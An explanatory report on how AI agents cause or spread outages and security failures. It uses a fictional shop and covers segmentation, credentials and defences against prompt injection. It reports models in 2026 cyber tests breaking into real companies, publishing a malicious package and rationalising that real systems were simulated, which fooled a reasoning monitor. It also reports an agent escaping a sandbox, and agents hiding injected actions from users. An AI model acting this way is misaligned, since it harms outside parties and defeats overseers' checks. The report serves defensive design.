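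Losing a service can also weaken a security barrier. The Exchange outage delayed a Microsoft function that removes malicious emails after delivery, because the function couldn't get current threat information. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) also describes problems with Safe Links, which checks web addresses before users open them. Depending on their employer's settings, some users may have seen an option to skip the check.

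An accident can thus make an attack possible. If the shop scans incoming email for prompt injection and the scanner stops working, the support agent can either keep reading mail unscanned or leave customers waiting. The shop should choose between these in advance. If the agent's output can reach the payment code, leaving mail unanswered for a few hours is usually better.

### Agents as operators of live systems

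Companies can also put agents in charge of repairs. When a conventional service fails at night, an alert wakes an engineer, who looks for the cause and may restart servers or move traffic. An agent could start this work sooner. During the Exchange outage, traffic collapsed around the world within about 20 minutes, roughly the time Microsoft took to send its first notice to customers.

Boris Tane argues that agents should respond to incidents first and call a person only when they meet something new, and he has founded a company to build such systems. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects some teams to do this and agents to fix many problems. But in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that agents will one day try to repair a complex fault they can't handle, make it worse and keep trying. He expects people to join late and have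 to understand the original fault and the agents' changes at the same time, perhaps while the agents undo people's repairs.

Hochstein made this prediction in August 2026 and gave no example. But simpler automation has already failed in a similar way. Microsoft's failover spread a failure by moving traffic away from frozen gateways, as its rules required. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also analysed an incident at a large gaming company in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. They trace metastable failures to groups of components that disturb one another as each tries to stabilise itself. An agent that can restart, move or reconfigure servers could become one of these components.

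The shop's coding agent might be told to restart the pipeline whenever it becomes slow. Each restart interrupts the builds in progress and sends them back to the queue. The queue grows, so the agent restarts the pipeline again. Every restart looks reasonable on its own, and the log shows an agent with valid credentials following its instructions.

Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise that it needs help. Tane's plan depends on the agent doing so, while Hochstein thinks agents will become harder to predict as they become more capable. A company can use an agent without settling this. It can let the agent investigate freely but have an ordinary program stop it and call an engineer after, say, two repairs that haven't improved the service. The agent's judgement then matters less. This sacrifices some of the speed that made the agent attractive, but only when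 it has already failed twice.

### Fixes that arrive faster than anyone can test them

AI can also contribute to an outage without running any part of the system that fails. Models now find security flaws so quickly that companies have far more patches to install. Each patch changes a working system and may break it.

Suppose one patch in 1,000 causes an outage. A company that installs 100 patches a month has about a 10% chance of at least one outage that month. If it installs 1,000, the chance is 63%. If the rush also leads it to test less and the failure rate doubles, the chance is 86%. The formula is 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is the failure rate and n is the number of patches. Delaying patches is also risky, because attackers can look for the flaws the patches fix.

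In the week after the Microsoft outage, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the NSA and bank outages to badly installed patches for flaws that AI had helped to find. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed a "deluge of patches" for some of the recent outages, without saying which.

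This explanation has some support. Forlini cites press reports that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix underlying problems, and compares the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs.

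These are mostly second-hand accounts from the week of the outages. Chase itself blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions involving other banks. A faulty patch could have introduced that bug, but so could any other change.

Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, saw little connection between the incidents. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), she called them cascading failures of a kind that had existed for decades, with "nothing to do with shipping code with AI". Her account doesn't rule out the patching explanation, because Warner's office was talking about AI finding flaws, not writing or shipping the fixes, and a patch can start a failure that then spreads through overload and retries. The Exchange defect also arrived in a fix, although that fix had run since July and Microsoft hasn't blamed a rush of patches.

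Outage data only weakly support the idea of a general wave. People in the US sent the website Downdetector nearly 6 million problem reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year, but a single failure at a popular email service can produce a huge number of reports. Over the previous 30 days, Downdetector counted three major outages, compared with a typical five. If patches were breaking systems everywhere, the monthly count should probably have risen too, although these are small numbers and many failures inside companies are never reported there.

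### The FAA ground stop

On Friday 13 November, while Microsoft was restoring email, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that the stop delayed more than 10,000 flights. Officials saw no sign of a cyberattack or a link to the Microsoft outage. The FAA said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment.

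The following Monday, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing to the recent outages. The idea was attractive because email, flights and banks had all failed within days of each other. Security expert Bruce Schneier told Walker that people see patterns everywhere and tend to interpret coincidences as conspiracies.

On 1 December, Scripps News' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) reported a more ordinary cause, which was that incompatible routers, the devices that direct traffic between networks, had flooded the FAA's network with messages. An agent stuck in a retry loop could have produced a similar flood, and the old equipment would have failed in much the same way. The only way to tell the two causes apart was to find out which machines were sending the messages.

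## Dividing the system so that failures stay local

A failure can't spread to a component that has no connection to the ones already affected. This applies to overloads, false notes and malicious instructions, so segmentation can help even before anyone knows which of them is spreading. But it rarely comes without drawbacks, because people usually added the connections for a reason.

Jing and colleagues reviewed research on isolating the parts of an agent system, and sort the places that need a check into five boundaries:

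| Boundary | What should stay separate | A finding from the research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User and agent | A user's request and the agent's standing instructions | Systems look safer in tests with one message than in long conversations |
| Agent and tool | A tool's output and the agent's choice of action | Every call can look harmless while the whole sequence does damage |
| Agent and execution | Choosing an action and carrying it out | Models trained to refuse harmful requests remain vulnerable when they operate a browser |
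| Agent and agent | One agent's message and another's instructions | Undoing a failure becomes much harder once agents share memory |
| System and environment | Outside documents and commands | Planted instructions can survive a realistic search step |

Researchers have fairly mature tests for attacks made by users or through outside documents. Their work on isolating agents from each other, repairing shared memory and handling failures that cross several boundaries is less systematic, although a cascade usually involves all three. The survey gives no figures for what isolation costs, so each company has to estimate this for its own system.

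### Network zones and outbound allow-lists

Most companies can start with the firewalls they already own. A network zone is a group of machines behind a firewall that blocks every connection not on a list. The shop could put the support agent in one zone and the coding agent in another. An outbound allow-list lets machines in a zone contact only the few outside addresses it names.

Companies have traditionally restricted incoming connections more strictly than outgoing ones. With agents, outgoing connections matter just as much, because an agent can use them to send data away or fetch new instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes a demonstration by Zenity Labs in which a prompt injection led an OpenClaw agent to add a Telegram chat connection, through which it then took messages from the attacker. An allow-list without Telegram would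 have blocked the connection regardless of what the model did.

The main drawback of an allowlist is inconvenience. A coding agent can't download a package or look up documentation until someone adds the address, and busy staff may respond by adding far too many. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This was part of a larger effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

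An allow-list doesn't stop data theft if the attacker can send the data to an approved address. The Nx attacker posted stolen credentials to repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts, and almost any programmer's allow-list would include GitHub.

### Sandboxes for running code

Agents that write code usually run it too. A sandbox keeps that code away from the other files and credentials on the machine. One kind of sandbox, a container, shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. Another kind, a virtual machine, has its own core, so a flaw is less likely to expose the rest of the machine, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly. Both kinds also block access to things the code may need. To test a payment form, for instance, the shop's coding agent needs a database, so somebody has to build one with invented customers.

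A sandbox can have a flaw that lets code out. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) describes how an agent at OpenAI exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet during a cybersecurity test. According to CTV News, the agent then breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Even a flawless sandbox contains code only while the code is running inside it. If the coding agent writes a harmful change in the sandbox, the build pipeline still collects it and deploys it to the payments service. In the Cline attack, the altered files likewise left the agent's job through a cache that the release workflow trusted.

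### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

Giving each agent its own identity limits what an attacker can access with one stolen credential and lets investigators see which agent did what. Reid and colleagues recommend identities that distinguish each running copy of an agent, since ten copies of the support agent could otherwise look like one in the logs.

Credentials should also expire quickly and cover only the task at hand. A 90-day token stolen at a random moment remains valid for another 45 days on average, compared with seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute token. When one agent hands work to another, Reid and colleagues advise passing on a narrower set of permissions than its own. The coding agent could then ask a sub-agent to run tests without giving it the ability to deploy code.

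Short-lived credentials make every agent depend on the service that issues them. If credentials last 15 minutes and the service goes down, all the agents stop within 15 minutes. The service is also an obvious target, because an attacker inside it can keep collecting new credentials, however quickly they expire.

An attacker who can steer an agent can misuse its credentials without stealing them. A coding agent that follows a malicious ticket acts as a confused deputy, requesting a valid credential and using it within its permissions. Task limits still help by reducing what the agent can do with the credential.

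### Separate memory stores

Shared memory can spread a mistake without any agent sending a message. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

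With separate stores, the empty file could have misled only the agent that made it, although o3 could still have repeated its claim in the chat. Splitting memory by customer also protects privacy. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it. A support agent can't leak other customers' information if it starts each customer's case with an empty prompt and can open only that customer's notes.

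Such an agent also can't notice that twelve customers have the same problem. A conventional program could count complaints by type and pass on only the totals, but it would miss patterns that nobody had thought to count. Separation fails when the agents share another channel, such as a ticket database, or when someone later gives one agent access to both stores.

### Copies that don't share faults

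Running two copies of a service protects against an outage only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each copy is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or just under an hour a year. If half of each copy's downtime comes from causes that take down both, both are down about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year.

Microsoft's gateways were copies of this second sort, since they all ran the defective code. A company can reduce shared faults by updating one copy and waiting before updating the other. This would also protect the shop from a bad change by the coding agent, provided the pipeline can't deploy to both copies of the payments service at once. But the delay leaves the second copy without security patches for longer. Each copy also needs enough spare capacity to take the other's traffic, or the ability to refuse some of it.

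It is hard to make models fail independently. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using a second model to check the first therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In AI Village, the false belief in the contact list spread even though the models came from different companies.

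### The agent that belongs to two segments

An agent with access to two segments reconnects them, whichever of these ways the system was divided. Suppose a company divides 100 components into ten separate segments of ten, so a failure can affect at most ten components. If it then installs an assistant that can read and write in every segment, a failure in any one can spread through the assistant to all the others.

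If the assistant can read all ten segments but write to only one, a failure in any segment can spread only to that one. Alternatively, the company can run ten copies of the assistant, one per segment, with separate credentials and no shared memory. The copies can't answer questions that need information from two segments, though answering such questions may be why the company wanted an assistant.

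A firewall can't solve this because it controls which machines connect, not what their messages mean. The shop can put its two agents in separate zones and block every direct connection between them, but both still need the ticket database. One agent can write a malicious sentence to the database and the other can read it, all over connections the firewall allows. To stop that, the shop also has to limit what those connections can carry.

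### Dividing the shop

The retailer makes two changes. First, it splits the notes store into support notes and coding notes, each open to only one agent. Second, it lets tickets reach the coding agent only as fixed fields, each with a list of permitted values. O'Brien's complaint now reaches the coding agent like this:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Page | Payment form |
| Input | Surname |
| Problem | Valid entry rejected |
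| Character involved | Apostrophe |

The support agent still chooses the values, but a conventional program rejects any that aren't on the lists. The coding agent's credential for the ticket database must give access to only these fields. Otherwise the agent could read the customer's original words stored beside them.

If the four lists have 8, 12, 10 and 6 entries, there are 8 × 12 × 10 × 6 = 5,760 possible tickets. The retailer wrote all the entries, so an attacker can choose among them but can't add a sentence about copying passwords.

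The calculation from the original map, now following only the arrows that carry outsiders' free text, ends much sooner:

| Round | Newly reached | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Inbound email | Outsiders write it |
| 1 | Support agent | It reads the inbox |
| 2 | Ticket database, support notes | The support agent writes to both |
| 3 | Nothing new | The coding agent receives only fixed fields and can't open the support notes |

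An outsider's text used to reach six of six components. It now reaches three of seven, the total having risen because there are two notes stores. Neither change would have achieved this alone:

| Change | Components an outsider's text can reach |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6 of 6 |
| Split the notes store only | 7 of 7 |
| Use fixed fields only | 6 of 6 |
| Both | 3 of 7 |

After either change alone, the text takes the other route. A retailer that tried the changes one at a time and kept only those that lowered the count would reject both.

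The division also limits how far failures spread when they start inside the shop. The next table shows each component's blast radius, which is the number of components its failure can affect, including the component itself.

| Where the failure starts | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support agent | 6 | 3 |
| Ticket database | 6 | 1 |
| Notes store | 6 | 3 for support notes, 4 for coding notes |
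| Coding agent | 6 | 4 |
| Repository and pipeline | 6 | 4 |
| Payments service | 1 | 1 |

The average falls from 5.2 of six components to 2.9 of seven. A failure that starts with the coding agent can still reach the payments service, because the agent's job includes deploying code there. But private code can no longer reach the support agent through a shared note and then leak out by email.

In return, the coding agent no longer sees the customers' own descriptions. A customer might write that the form fails only after she changes her delivery country. An engineer needs to know that, but none of the fields can hold it. A person would have to read such complaints and describe the fault to the coding agent in their own words, because pasting in the customer's text would reopen the old route to the agent. If the shop gets 50 tickets a day and one in ten needs this, the person would handle five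 a day.

Fixed fields can also prevent accidents. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company chatbot passes a travel request to a booking agent as a sentence that doesn't mention the departure airport or the class of ticket. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the request had fields for the airport and the class, the agent would find them empty and ask for the missing details.

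A permitted value can still be false. The support agent might misread a complaint, or an attacker might send 200 emails from different addresses saying that the payment form rejects valid cards. The coding agent would then receive 200 well-formed, consistent tickets and might loosen the card check. The count of three describes only where an outsider's words can go, but an outsider can also influence the coding agent through the values in the tickets. The retailer therefore needs another rule about which actions such tickets may trigger.

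The result also depends on nobody adding a new connection. For example, the access to payment error logs considered earlier would raise the count from three to all seven.

### The test environments of 2026

AI companies test how well unreleased models can attack computers, and these tests are safe only if they are isolated from real systems. In a common test, the model must break into a mock machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. During 2026, several AI companies found that models taking such tests had broken into the systems of real companies instead.

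The barrier was supposed to be a test environment without an internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the environment. The prompts told the Claude models that they had no internet access.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the environments had internet access to make the tests realistic. According to the source, the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run.

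Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents in July:

- One model was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching several hundred rows of data.
- Another, described earlier, published a malicious package in a public library.
- A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

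In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, so at least one environment had been open for about six months before anyone noticed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

Three other developers had similar incidents in tests run by Irregular. OpenAI reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for its model's unintended internet access. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, although it reportedly took no information from them (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). According to a report quoted by Willison (2026), Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

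The four developers shared a weakness because they used the same testing company, although they were competitors with separate models and their tests might have looked independent. Microsoft's gateways also shared a weakness. In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, the barrier existed and the agent got through it.

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they explained away evidence that the systems were real and took harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Both accounts can be right, since the open connection gave the models a way out and their behaviour determined how much damage they did. In a later simulation of such a test, Mythos 5, the model that had published the package, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two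 newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models are clearly better, but a company couldn't safely rely on either of them instead of isolation. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

In August Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Its new rules for cybersecurity tests are:

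- The environment has no internet access by default and can reach only the service that runs the model.
- The keys for that service stay outside the environment.
- Someone verifies the configuration before every evaluation.
- The prompt states which systems the model may attack, and gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.

The last rule matters because the old wording gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Wording in a prompt doesn't remove a connection between systems, and in this case it made the open connection more dangerous.

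Extra layers of protection help only if they don't fail for the same reason. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and found that it would have missed the malicious package, because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to conclude that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A model's reasoning can't influence a firewall, but someone needs to check that the firewall is on.

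### Segments that belong to other organisations

Anthropic couldn't see a setting on Irregular's machines, and many companies will face the same problem as they connect their agents to those of suppliers and customers. Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute wrote their August 2026 framework for these situations. It distinguishes systems where one organisation governs all the agents, systems where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no shared authority.

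Suppose the shop's support agent deals with an agent at a courier company, which reports on parcels and claims payment for deliveries. The two companies have a contract, but neither controls the other's agent. Applied to this case, the framework's advice looks like this:

| The retailer can't... | Alone, it can... | If the courier agrees, it can... |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect the courier's agent or what it has read | Treat its messages as untrusted and keep a separate prompt for dealing with it | Test both agents together |
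| Be sure what the courier means by "delivered" | Have its own agent ask when something is unclear | Define the terms and the message format |
| Read the courier's logs | Record everything its own agents do | Keep shared records that each company signs |
| Take back customer data it has sent | Send only what the task needs, with placeholders for the rest | Plan a joint response to leaks |
| Reverse a payment by itself | Require a person's approval above a set amount | Add a cooling-off period |

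Fixed fields offer less protection here than inside the shop, because two companies can use the same word differently. The courier might mark a parcel "delivered" when it reaches a local depot, while the retailer takes that to mean the customer has it. Both agents would then handle a valid message correctly, but payment would still go out for a parcel that hasn't arrived.

Placeholders let an agent work without seeing private data. The support agent writes a message with a placeholder where O'Brien's address should be, and a conventional program inserts the address only if the courier is allowed to have it. A malicious message can't make the agent reveal an address it never received. Once the courier has the address, though, the retailer has to trust the courier to keep it private.

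Mistakes with permissions are also harder to undo across a company boundary. In another example from the framework, a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then realises that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only once, when negotiations began several days earlier, so it agrees a price above the new limit. A manager could cancel the order if it were inside one company, but the supplier now has a deal, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again at the moment of purchase would have prevented this without the supplier's help.

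Some failures are invisible to every participant. If hundreds of retailers' agents switch to the same courier after a small price cut, each retailer sees one sensible decision while the courier's service collapses under the load. Reid and colleagues recommend shared monitoring that can slow or pause activity across all the participants. This requires someone to run the system and competitors willing to give it their data.

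The framework lists possible controls without measuring or ranking them. Much of its evidence about agents from different organisations comes from simulations, because the companies consulted rarely connect such agents on purpose. But a company can end up in an open environment by accident. For example, if O'Brien used her own AI assistant to write to the shop, the support agent would be exchanging messages with an agent that the retailer knows nothing about and has no contract with.

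For open environments, Reid and colleagues suggest either limiting what an agent can do or relying on voluntary standards, such as public registries that identify agents. They consider most of that infrastructure immature, so for now the retailer would do better to limit the agent. It could let the support agent answer questions and file tickets, but leave refunds and address changes to staff. Customers would wait longer for refunds, but a stranger's agent couldn't persuade the support agent to issue one.

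## Restricting what untrusted information can trigger

Leaving refunds to staff is slow and gives up part of what the retailer wanted an agent for. A model that ignores strangers' instructions, or a filter that catches those instructions before they reach the model, would be easier to use. Both are worth having and have improved a lot since 2025, but they only make an unauthorised refund less likely, and a trust boundary has to stop every request that lacks permission.

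### How well models resist injected instructions

Some of the best evidence comes from competitions in which members of the public attack agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, of which over 60,000 succeeded. The security company Gray Swan then ran a competition, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, on instructions hidden in outside data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

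The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse the results, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, because the attackers could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for.

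Attacks kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, and even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so a company that runs several models can't assume that an attack on one will fail on the rest.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In July, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 1,130 attacks from a follow-up round. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the previous Opus model and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

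Such rankings depend on the test. In Anthropic's comparison, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did much worse than Sol, at 43.9%. In OpenAI's own tests, Luna did slightly better, with indirect attacks succeeding on average 2.94% of the time against Luna and 3.77% against Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Anthropic also measured the additional effect of its filters, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second filter also checked the agent's outgoing actions.

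| Test of Claude Opus 5, with extended thinking | Attempts that succeeded, model alone | With filters | Scenarios with a success, model alone | With filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing, 10 attempts per scenario | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

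In the coding test, only about one attempt in 180 succeeded against the model on its own, but within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in a third of the scenarios. The share of scenarios matters more to the shop because attackers can keep trying. However, real attackers know less about their target than those in the test did, and repeated attempts may get them detected.

The browsing result led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the article also mentions OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the true failure rate could still be about 2%, and that estimate applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test.

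Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested four versions of Gemini and several open-weight models against automated attackers that adjust to their target, and the strongest attackers beat even the most robust models. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a bigger collection may contain the same attack many times over.

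An agent may not report an attack when it encounters one. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, attacks compromised the agent in 19.6% of runs on average by one measure and 15.4% by another, but no model openly refused in more than 1% of runs. An operator who relies on logged refusals to detect attacks will miss nearly all of them.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that agents need defences in the system's design as well as in the model. Jing and colleagues see the same idea behind much recent work, which enforces boundaries through a system's structure instead of relying on a prompt.

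### Labels for trust and sensitivity

Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity and blocks actions that the labels do not allow. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s, partly to keep secrets on military computers from leaking into public files. An ordinary program does the labelling and checking, without needing to detect whether an email is malicious.

Suppose O'Brien finally gets her payment through, but the shop charges her £40 twice. She emails to ask for one payment back, and the shop's support agent has a refund tool. The program gives each piece of data two labels. The trust label records whether an outsider could have written or altered the data, and the sensitivity label lists who may read it.

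| Data | Trust | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's standing instructions | Trusted | Anyone |
| O'Brien's email | Untrusted | O'Brien, staff |
| Payment record for her order | Trusted | O'Brien, staff |
| The agent's refund request | Untrusted | O'Brien, staff |

The last row follows from the others, because an output takes the most restrictive labels of all its inputs. If the inputs have reader lists R₁, …, Rₙ, the output's readers are the people on every list, R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ, and the output is trusted only if every input is.

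"Inputs" here means everything in the model's prompt, since nobody can tell which sentence influenced the answer. The labels also cover the decision to call a tool. The £40 in the agent's refund request may match the trusted payment record, but the request is still untrusted because the email prompted it.

The retailer then writes a policy for each tool:

| Tool | Allowed if | Otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
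| Look up the sender's orders | Always | |
| Write a ticket | Always, but the ticket keeps its labels | |
| Send an email | The recipient may read everything in the prompt | Block |
| Issue a refund | The request is trusted | Ask a member of staff |

O'Brien's request now goes like this:

1. The mail program labels her email as it arrives.
2. The support agent reads it and looks up her order.
3. The agent requests a £40 refund. The program works out that the request is untrusted and puts it in a queue for staff instead of calling the payments service.
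4. An employee checks the payment record and approves. The employee's decision is trusted, so the program makes the refund, taking the amount and the card from the record.
5. The agent tells O'Brien, who is on the list of readers.

If a thief emails to ask for £4,000 on a different card, step 3 stops the request even if the model accepts the email as genuine. The attacker can't get past this check by rewording the email, which is its main advantage over a better model or filter. But the protection depends on correct labels, a sensible policy and a program that every tool call has to go through.

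### When labels leave the agent with nothing to do

Now suppose the agent searches its notes for similar cases before answering O'Brien, and finds a complaint that only a customer called Murphy and the staff may read. Only the staff are on both lists of permitted readers, so the agent can no longer reply to O'Brien. Similarly, a single untrusted web page makes everything the agent does afterwards untrusted. This buildup of restrictions, known as label creep, may leave an agent that runs all day able to do little except write notes, which pass the same restrictions on to whoever reads them next.

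Starting each customer's case with an empty prompt removes some of it. Removing the rest requires approved conversions, which are small conventional programs that take restricted data and produce a value with less restrictive labels. They are reasonably safe if the retailer has chosen all the possible values, so that an outsider can only pick among them.

The tickets with fixed fields are a conversion of this kind. Their values can still be false, so the conversion should make a ticket trusted only for certain actions. For example, a ticket saying that the payment form rejects valid cards could start a test, written by the retailer, that enters valid cards into a copy of the form. If the form accepts them all, no further action follows, however many tickets arrive. If it rejects one, the coding agent can propose a repair, and a member of staff decides whether to deploy it.

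The same approach can speed up refunds. A program checks whether the payment records show two identical charges to one card within an hour. If they do, it refunds the second charge to that card, up to £50. O'Brien's email can start the check but has no effect on the result. She gets her money within seconds, and the thief gets nothing.

Conversions that relax the sensitivity label need a limit on how often they run. A yes-or-no answer about a secret reveals at most one bit, but a hundred such answers can reveal a 12-character password.

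### Two models, one without tools

Labels can show that a request is untrusted, but it is better if the model that makes requests never reads a stranger's words. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant in two. A privileged model has the tools and sees only trusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them:

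1. An employee asks for a summary of O'Brien's latest email.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores it under a name, such as VAR1, and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes one, which the controller stores as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2 to the employee.

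An instruction in the email may corrupt the summary, but it won't reach a model that can act on it unless the controller mistakenly passes text from the email to the privileged model, for instance in an error message that quotes it. Willison proposed the design without benchmarking it, and expected it to make assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use.

The design also leaves a gap, because untrusted data can still end up in a tool call. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send O'Brien the invoice for the order she mentions in her email. If the email gives Murphy's order number, the quarantined model extracts it, the controller fetches Murphy's invoice and the assistant sends it to O'Brien. This exposes Murphy's private details even though no model obeyed a hidden instruction.

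### CaMeL

CaMeL closes this gap by adding labels to the two-model design. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). It turns the user's request into a program before any model reads untrusted data. For the invoice, the steps are:

1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and a list of tools, and writes a short program. The program finds O'Brien's latest email, gets the order number from it, fetches the invoice and sends it to the address in her customer record.
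2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. At the line that needs the order number, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must return a value of the right type.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Anything the program calculates from a value inherits those restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the policy. Only Murphy and the staff may read Murphy's invoice, so the email to O'Brien does not go out.

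Text in the email can change the order number but can't add a line to the program. Changing the number helps the sender only if the policy lets O'Brien read the resulting invoice.

With its guarantees in force, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office, banking, travel and chat tasks. The same kind of agent without a defence completed 84%. CaMeL also needed about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output for a typical task, so the cost of running the model would rise by a similar factor.

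The loss of seven percentage points is modest, but it doesn't include the time spent writing policies. The paper's term "provable security" means only that no tool call in CaMeL breaks the policy, provided the interpreter works correctly. The policy could still be wrong, or the quarantined model could misread the email. A careful attacker might also learn something from side effects, such as how often a loop ran or whether the program stopped with an error.

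CaMeL suits requests whose steps are known in advance. It can't write a full program for "fix whatever O'Brien reports", because the steps depend on what she wrote. No employee makes a request when mail comes in, so the retailer could write standing requests, such as "turn each complaint into a ticket with fixed fields".

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES. FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. It labels the conversation itself, and the labels become more restrictive as the model reads more.

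FIDES can store a tool's result under a name and keep the contents out of the conversation. The model can then pass the stored result to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it in a fixed form, such as yes or no. It can also read the contents, but then the whole conversation takes on their labels and the policy may block some tools.

In the shop, the support agent could ask the isolated model whether an email is about a refund, a delivery or a fault, and choose the next step from the answer. If a complaint fits none of the three, the agent would have to read the email itself, and then could not issue refunds for the rest of that conversation. Compared with CaMeL, this approach lets the agent react to what it finds, but the agent may discover halfway through a task that it can't finish.

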